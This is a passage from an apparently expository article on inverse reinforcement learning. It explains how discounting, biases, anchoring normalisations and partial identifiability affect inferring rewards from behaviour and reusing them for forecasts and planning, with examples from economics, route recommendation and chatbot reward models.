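The standard models all discount exponentially, so each further step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. *Hyperbolic* discounting better fits experiments with people and other animals. It gives a reward after t steps a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and slowly later.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the consequences with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30, while going home has a reward of 0. With k = 1, the full plan is worth

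−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so the agent wants to buy a membership and exercise. Once it has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

A *resolute* agent deals with this conflict by sticking to its original plan and exercising. A *naive* one buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* one foresees that it would go home and doesn't buy the membership. With exponential discounting, all three would behave the same way.

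Skalse and Abate leave open what happens if an analyst mistakes a hyperbolic agent for an exponential one, but we can calculate it for this example. At temperature 1, a naive agent buys the membership 73% of the time and, having bought it, exercises 27% of the time. An analyst who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent with exponential discounting concludes that going home, which is worth 0, is the better choice after buying. The analyst therefore infers that the membership is valuable in itself and, from the 73% purchase rate, assigns buying it a reward of +1 instead of −1.

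If a club then sold a membership card that gave no access to a gym, the analyst would predict that 73% of such people would buy it, but only 27% would. A shopping assistant acting on the inferred reward would buy the card every time.

A sophisticated agent buys a membership only 27% of the time, and the same analyst infers the correct reward of −1 from this. The size of the error depends on whether people foresee their own changes of mind as well as on how they discount.

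Even an analyst who knows exactly how the agent discounts can't recover the whole reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of naive and sophisticated softmax agents determines the reward only up to a modified form of shaping. In nearly every environment, this isn't enough to find the best policy for an exponential discounter, unless that discounter gives the next step the same weight relative to the current one as the agent does. In the gym example, this would require a discount factor of 0.5, which is far lower than most people would want for retirement planning.

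### Learning people's biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn how a demonstrator plans instead of assuming it. They simulated 12 demonstrators on grids of 196 squares. Some were perfect maximisers, and others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically or misjudged risks, with and without random errors. They used a neural network to represent the planner and assumed that each demonstrator planned the same way on every grid.

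Two versions of the program each added an assumption to get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The first learned the planner from 7,000 grids where it was given the reward, then inferred the reward on 1,000 others. The second was given no rewards, but started from a nearly optimal planner and adjusted it. The table shows what share of the maximum true reward a machine collected by acting on the inferred reward, and how many of the perfect demonstrator's actions the program predicted after the walls had moved.

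| Planner | Reward, all demonstrators | Reward, perfect demonstrator | Actions predicted, perfect demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Learned from known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Learned from a near-optimal start | 86% | 89% | 64% |
| Learned from scratch | 3% | 3% | 72% |

The program that learned from scratch predicted behaviour best, but the reward it inferred was almost worthless. Its score was the same for all 12 demonstrators, which suggests that the planner had learned to ignore the reward, as in the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's useless pairs. So accurate predictions in a new environment are not evidence that a program has separated what someone wants from how they plan.

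Shah and colleagues were cautious about the successful versions, because a neural planner is only approximate. For the perfect demonstrator, an exact planner collected 98% of the maximum reward, so the approximation lost more reward than learning the biases typically gained.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) do not use a planner. They train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. The network came close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor.

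The method requires people to behave the same way during training and use. A network trained on naive gym members could infer the wrong rewards for sophisticated ones, and people may make mistakes differently in a new environment. Someone also has to supply the known rewards, so the normative assumptions enter through the training data.

Biases can also vary within a single set of demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers people who attend to some features of a task and neglect others. A robot could easily mistake this neglect for indifference to those features. The robot therefore draws attention to the neglected features, asks for more demonstrations, and assumes that the earlier and later demonstrations differ in accuracy.

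A bias can even make behaviour more informative if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes an agent near a hole, with a different reward on either side. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so its behaviour doesn't show which reward it prefers. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

People may also still be learning what they like while someone observes them, as when a viewer tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer in this case. If the observer assumes only that the viewer's average shortfall from the best choice approaches zero over time, the viewer's choices reveal which option is best but not by how much. For example, a viewer who likes thrillers best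 and watches nothing else from the start would satisfy this assumption without showing how much less they like comedies.

If the viewer instead chooses by softmax and gradually learns the true values, the observer can use how often the viewer picks each option to recover the whole reward up to a constant. The observer would need that reward to predict whether the viewer would accept a comedy at half the price.

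## How can an inferred reward be reused when it is not fully known?

An analyst often has to use an inferred reward without knowing which reward in the feasible set is the true one. This does no harm if every reward in the set leads to the same answer to the analyst's question. If the answers differ, the analyst can look for a decision that is acceptable under all of the rewards.

### Forecasts that need no anchor

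Suppose the government is considering two schemes to get worn cars off the road. One pays a bonus of 1 for replacing a worn car. The other takes 25% off the cost, which is also worth 1 to the car household because its true reward for replacing is −4. The table shows the forecasts from the true reward and from the two anchors compared earlier.

| Reward used | Worn cars replaced now | With a bonus of 1 | With 25% off |
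|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| Replacing set to 0 | 69% | 75% | 69% |
| Keeping set to 0 | 69% | 75% | 61% |

All three rewards lead to the right forecast for the bonus. For the discount, one analyst applies the 25% reduction to a value of zero, so predicts no change. The other has inferred that the household enjoys trading in worn cars, so reduces that enjoyment by 25% and predicts fewer replacements.

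If a household is modelled as a softmax expert, the rewards that fit its behaviour differ only by potential shaping. Adding 1 to the same entry in each reward leaves those differences unchanged, so the rewards still imply the same behaviour. Cutting that entry by a percentage changes each reward by a different amount, so the rewards no longer differ only by shaping and can imply different behaviour.

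*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) works out which forecasts are safe in this sense for almost any change to a decision problem. If only the rewards change, forecasts are safe under any transition law for three kinds of change: adding amounts fixed in advance, multiplying every reward by the same number, and adding an amount that is the same for every state and action. For any other change to the rewards, they are safe only under special transition laws. The forecast welfare effect of a fixed bonus is also safe. Under any anchor, the household gains 2.1 in total value if it starts with a worn car and 1.4 if it starts with a sound one.

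"Fixed in advance" must mean fixed in units of reward. A 500-euro bonus qualifies only if the analyst knows how much reward a euro brings, and learning that from behaviour requires data in which prices varied.

Withdrawing an option is also safe, as long as the remaining options keep their consequences. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that adding an option is safe only if it is a kind of mixture of the old ones, in both its reward and its effects. An analyst could predict how the household would respond to an offer to toss a coin between keeping and replacing, but not to a car-sharing scheme. Even knowing the exact reward for car sharing would not be enough, because adding 10 to all the old rewards fits the past behaviour just as well and makes car sharing look worse by comparison.

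### An entry subsidy for firms

Economists face this problem when they study why firms enter and leave markets. They cannot use firms' behaviour to separate the cost of entering, the yearly running cost and the scrap value a firm recovers when it leaves. In *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013) list many published studies that set the scrap value to zero and several that set the running cost to zero instead. The studies usually call this a normalisation.

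Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested the effect of these anchors on a simulated firm. The firm pays 9 to enter the market and 5.5 a year to operate, and it recovers a scrap value of 10 on leaving. Setting the scrap value to zero makes the firm appear to receive 0.5 for entering, because nothing else would explain why it enters so readily. Setting the running cost to zero instead gives an entry cost of 113.5 and a scrap value of 120. The table shows the probability that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low, which is 73% without any change.

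| Change | True rewards | Scrap value set to 0 | Running cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 0.9 for entering | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% off the entry cost | 80% | 73% | 100% |
| Demand follows a new pattern | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Entry cost copied from another market | 91% | 82% | 100% |

In the second row, a researcher who sets the scrap value to zero would report that the subsidy slightly discourages entry and makes firms worse off, because the subsidised cost is then negative and taking 10% off it acts as a tax. A researcher who sets the running cost to zero would expect firms to enter and leave constantly to profit from the inflated scrap value.

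The same weakness affects a well-known 1987 study in which John Rust inferred the costs behind a bus company's decisions to replace engines and then predicted its demand for engines at other replacement costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that behaviour alone cannot support the prediction if the new cost is a percentage of the old one. Rust also assumed that a replacement costs the same at every mileage and that an engine with no mileage costs nothing to run.

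### When the transition law changes

Moving to the coast changes the household's transition law, and the two anchors then give different results, as shown earlier. Comparing a household that always keeps its car with one that always replaces it shows why. Behaviour at home determines the difference in total reward between these two habits. Starting with a sound car, always keeping is worth 27.1 more under every reward that fits that behaviour. On the coast, the difference is 23.1 under the true reward but still 27.1 for the analyst who set the reward for keeping to 0, because in that analyst's version wear and tear does not lower the reward.

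In general, let F₀ be the transition law of the anchor action, written as a table of probabilities, and F that of some other action. An error in the anchor carries over to the other action's reward multiplied by

(I − γF)(I − γF₀)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A forecast for a new transition law is the same under every anchor only if this product has the same value in the source and the target for every action. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give the same condition for a change in the discount factor. Few changes of practical interest satisfy it, although the company-car firms where the driver's choice has no effect do, since the product is then I at both firms.

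Aguirregabiria and Suzuki show how badly a forecast can go wrong otherwise. In their simulation, shops must own land, and land prices average 10 in one region and 9 in another. Costs are the same in both regions, but the researcher doesn't know that and wants to find out how much of the difference in behaviour comes from land prices alone.

If the expensive region had the cheaper region's pattern of prices, firms would be less likely to enter at any given price because they could expect land to become cheaper. Firms already in the market would be more likely to sell before their land lost value. A researcher who sets the scrap value to zero predicts the opposite. At a land price of 10, the forecast probability of entry rises from 5.3% to 7.3%. With no resale value in the model, only the running cost can explain why high land prices drive firms out. The estimated running cost therefore rises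 by 0.17 per unit of land price, compared with the true figure of 0.03, so an expected fall in land prices appears to make staying more profitable.

Averaging over all prices hides part of this error. Entry becomes more common overall, rising from 7.1% to 10.4%, because low prices occur more often. The researcher predicts 15.1%, which is too high but in the right direction, so the model would look accurate to someone who checked only the direction of the average.

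The change in the pattern of demand in the previous table is an exception, because it altered the transition law and yet every anchor gave the right answer. The researcher can measure demand's effect on profit separately, from prices and quantities. The firm has no influence over demand, and the unknown costs do not depend on it. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that under these conditions the forecast does not depend on the anchor when the way such an outside variable moves is changed, and they argue that most published forecasts of this type meet the conditions. The argument relies on the assumed formula for profit. If high demand also raised the scrap value, say because rivals would pay more for the premises, the forecast would again depend on the anchor.

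### Evidence that can replace an anchor

Some data contain a variable that can substitute for a second environment. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest the quality of local public schools, which may raise future land prices without affecting a shop's running costs. Shops in towns with good and bad schools then face different transition laws for land prices but have the same running costs. If school quality changes those laws enough, and affects at most one of the entry cost and the scrap value, the researcher can recover the running cost, entry cost and scrap value up to constants. These estimates are enough to forecast the effect of a new pattern of land prices, but not of a new discount factor, because the missing constant in the scrap value then matters.

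Market prices can also help. In a study of American farmland, Kalouptsidi and colleagues treated a field's sale price as a measure of its value to the owner. This gives the value function V, which behaviour does not determine, so no anchor is needed. They compared the result with an earlier approach that set the cost of leaving a field without crops to zero.

| | Zero anchor | With land prices |
|---|---|---|
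| Cost of planting again after crops, per acre | $722 | $1,229 |
| Cost of planting after one year without crops | $2,584 | $1,119 |
| Response of cropland to higher crop returns (elasticity) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Effect of a fertilizer tax on cropland | +32% | −16% |

Higher crop returns are close to a fixed addition, so the two approaches agree exactly. For the tax, the researchers subtracted a tenth of the inferred benefit of resting the land from the reward for planting again immediately. Their printed formula adds this amount, which doesn't match their explanation or their results. With the zero anchor, resting the land appears to raise the cost of planting by $1,862, so the supposed tax becomes a subsidy of $186 an acre.

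The data reject the zero anchor. The confidence intervals for the planting costs are wide, however, so the 16% fall is much less certain than the failure of the other estimate. Using land prices also requires assuming that a field's price equals its value to a typical owner.

Without such evidence, an analyst can report a range. Suppose that a worn car is worth less in part exchange than a sound one, so that replacing it costs up to 3 more. These are the rewards at either end:

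| Extra cost of replacing a worn car | Keep sound | Replace sound | Keep worn | Replace worn | Worn cars replaced on the coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true) | 0 | −4 | −2 | −4 | 49% |
| 3 | 0.54 | −4 | −2.3 | −7 | 27% |

Both fit the household's behaviour at home. The analyst can say that the household will replace between 27% and 49% of its worn cars on the coast. This range is imprecise, but it shows that the rate will fall from 69%. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, provide methods to calculate such intervals and account for sampling error in them.

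### Planning for the worst case

A forecast can be a range, but a machine that manages the household's car has to choose an action. Most methods pick some reward from the feasible set and plan as if it were the true one. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) object that nothing justifies the choice and that the user never learns how large the resulting loss could be.

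They propose to define the loss for the intended use, work out for each possible decision the largest loss that any reward in the feasible set would imply, and choose the decision for which this is smallest:

choose x to minimise (the maximum over feasible rewards r of the loss from x under r)

For planning in a new environment, the decision x is a policy, and its loss under r is how much worse it performs there than the best policy for r. The framework can also use other evidence, such as the statement "this trip was better than that one". Such a statement rules out some rewards, and the feasible set contains the rewards consistent with all the statements.

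Suppose the household arrives on the coast with a worn car, and the machine can either replace every worn car or never replace one. If the extra cost of replacing a worn car is 0, never replacing loses 3.4. If the extra cost is 3, always replacing loses 2.9. The machine can reduce its worst-case expected loss to 1.6 by tossing a weighted coin once at the start, with a 53% chance of choosing to always replace, and sticking to the result.

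Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest possible worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the task. If the true reward is in the feasible set, the expected loss can't exceed this value. When the value is too large to accept, no policy is safe, and the options are to collect more evidence or settle for a weaker guarantee.

The number can be zero even when the reward is not fully known. If a dealer's price list shows that the extra cost is at most 1.5, always replacing is the best plan under every remaining reward, so the machine can't go wrong by choosing it. Predicting what someone will do can require more knowledge of their reward than choosing well for them. In this case, a forecast of what the household itself would do still ranges from 38% to 49%.

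Sometimes the goal is to estimate how much better one policy is than another. Here, always replacing could be anywhere from 2.9 worse to 3.4 better than never replacing. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.2 better, which could be wrong by as much as 3.2. Lazzati and Metelli give an algorithm for such comparisons, Rob-ReL, with guarantees on how much data and computation it needs.

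They also consider a user who wants a reward function but has no particular task in mind. The safest choice is then the reward that minimises the largest distance to any feasible reward. This reward may lie outside the feasible set, in which case it does not explain the observed behaviour.

### Planning with the average reward

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, also by Lazzati and Metelli, uses the average of the feasible rewards, their *centroid*, instead of the worst of them. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards for each action in each state, with weights that depend only on how often the policy takes that action in that state. The policy that does best on average over the feasible rewards is therefore the best policy for the average reward, so an analyst needs to plan only once, however many rewards are feasible.

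To average over the feasible set, the analyst must choose a weight for each reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* derives explicit formulas for the centroid under particular weightings, including one for an expert who never makes mistakes. That formula gives the centroid up to scale, which doesn't affect how the centroid ranks policies.

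If every extra cost between 0 and 3 is equally likely, the average is 1.5. Planning with that average cost favours always replacing, by a margin of 0.2.

| Plan on the coast | Loss if the extra cost is 0 | Loss if it is 3 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always replace (best for the average reward) | 0 | 2.9 | 0.68 |
| Never replace | 3.4 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Weighted coin (best in the worst case) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.79 |

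The centroid gives no protection if the extra cost is actually 3. It can also be sensitive to where the range ends. If the analyst allows costs up to 4, the average rises to 2, and the better plan is then never to replace.

### When caution costs more than it saves

The coin reduces the largest loss from 2.9 to 1.6, but it raises the average loss from 0.68 to 0.79. A company managing cars for thousands of households with different trade-in costs would do better with the average reward, since better results for some households would offset losses on others. Caution makes more sense for a single, irreversible decision where one large loss would be much worse than several small ones.

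This approach can serve an ordinary household badly when the feasible set contains rewards that nobody believes in. If the analyst allows extra costs of up to 10, the coin comes up "replace" only 16% of the time, and a household whose extra cost is really 0 loses 2.8. With no limit on the extra cost, the worst-case loss is infinite for every plan that ever replaces a worn car. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1, but the analyst still has to decide what 0 and 1 correspond to.

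Worst-case planning also protects only against rewards in the set. If the household has mistaken beliefs, or if the analyst is wrong about how it chooses, the true reward may be outside the set, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. Making the set larger to allow for this brings back the problem of excessive caution.

### How different are two rewards?

When researchers know the true reward, as in a simulation, they can measure how far the inferred reward is from it. The measures EPIC, DARD and STARC remove the effects of shaping and scale before comparing the two.

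EPIC does this without using any transition law. In the two-room house, it gives a distance of zero between the true reward and the one given on arrival in room X, and a positive distance between the true reward and the one given for choosing door L. This correctly predicts what happens when the builder swaps the doors. But the calculation uses a fixed discount factor, so a distance of zero at 0.9 does not reveal that the arrival reward will fail at 0.5. EPIC also compares rewards on moves that can never happen, such as going through L and arriving in Y, where a learned reward may take arbitrary values.

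DARD compares rewards by using the transition law to focus on moves that are possible or nearly possible. The distance it gives between the true reward and the reward for choosing L is zero in the original house but positive in the altered house.

STARC measures the differences between two rewards that affect how they rank policies in one particular environment. The rewards at the two ends of the household's range, with extra costs of 0 and 3, have a distance of zero at home, as do any two rewards that fit a softmax expert. On the coast, one way of calculating the distance gives 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. That seems small for two rewards with different best plans, but the mistake of never replacing is also fairly small. It loses 3.4, about 14% of the 23.4 gap between the best and worst possible plans.

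A researcher should calculate the DARD or STARC distance between two rewards using the target environment's transition law and discount factor. A low distance calculated for the source environment shows only that the two rewards fit the same behaviour.

Outside simulations, nobody has the true reward to compare with. An analyst can still measure the distance between feasible rewards in the target, to see whether the remaining uncertainty matters there. A check that takes less work is to repeat a forecast under several anchors that differ by more than a constant. Anchors of 0 and −4 for replacing a car give the same forecast for the coast, but they differ only by a constant, so this is no evidence that the forecast is safe.

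Training a new policy on the inferred reward in the changed environment is the most direct test. It requires someone who can judge the result. As the sepsis simulator showed, success in one target environment is also weak evidence of success in others.

### Route preferences from 110 million trips

The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used a model with 360 million parameters to infer from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Rawat and Rust report that the recommended routes improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

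The model has more parameters than there are trips, and many different rewards would explain the same routes. This matters less for recommending routes, because some differences between rewards don't change which route is best. Suppose we add 5 to the reward for every road into one junction and subtract 5 from the reward for every road out of it. If travellers don't discount within a trip, any route through the junction gains 5 and loses 5, so the best route between any two other places stays the same. For trips that start or end at the junction, all routes change by the same amount. This change is an example of potential shaping, and it can't affect recommendations on the existing roads, whatever the destination.

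Shaping could affect other uses of the same reward. To predict how many people would use a new bridge, the model would have to give the bridge a reward based on features such as length and slope, and any shaping hidden in the rewards of the surrounding roads would distort the comparison. A forecast of where people will go could also be wrong, since the junction now looks 5 better as a destination. The improvement in route quality is good evidence that the reward works for routes, but it doesn't test either of these uses.

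Reward models for chatbots have a similar limitation. When people compare two answers to the same prompt, their choices show which answer is better and by how much, but the scores would fit those choices equally well if the same number were added to every answer to that prompt. The added number doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it does matter if a developer compares scores between prompts, for instance to find the kinds of question that the chatbot handles worst.

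Applying a reward model to a new kind of prompt is riskier, because the circumstances behind people's judgements may change too. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a standard reward model on mixed judgements, and it failed on a quarter of the trick prompts, where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

### What has changed, and what evidence does it call for?

Before reusing a reward, an analyst can go through the possible changes in this order. If several apply, each needs its own evidence.

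1. **Has the agent's reward changed, or the need behind it?** Measure the need in both settings, or observe the agent at the level of need that it will have in the target. A formula fitted at one level is weak evidence about another.
2. **Did the agent have true beliefs in the source?** Look for tasks with known rewards that reveal what it expected. To forecast its behaviour in the target, find out what it will believe there as well.
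3. **Does the agent choose in the way the model assumes?** Check the inferred reward against cases where its wishes are clear from other evidence. A good fit to its behaviour is not enough.
4. **Are some rewards going up or down by fixed amounts, or is an option disappearing?** If nothing else changes, the source behaviour is sufficient. For a percentage change, establish the actual level of the reward first.
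5. **Is there a new option?** Observe people choosing it somewhere, unless it is a mixture of options they already have.
6. **Has the transition law changed?** If the change affects only outside variables whose effect on the reward is known, the source behaviour may be enough. Otherwise, find a second environment, market prices that reveal values, or an anchor with independent support.
7. **Has the discount factor changed?** Look for behaviour under a different discount factor or transition law, and check that the reward does not already include the value of later outcomes.
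8. **What if the evidence is not available?** Calculate the answer for the whole range of plausible rewards. Act if the worst loss is acceptable, and otherwise collect the evidence that would rule out the rewards causing it.
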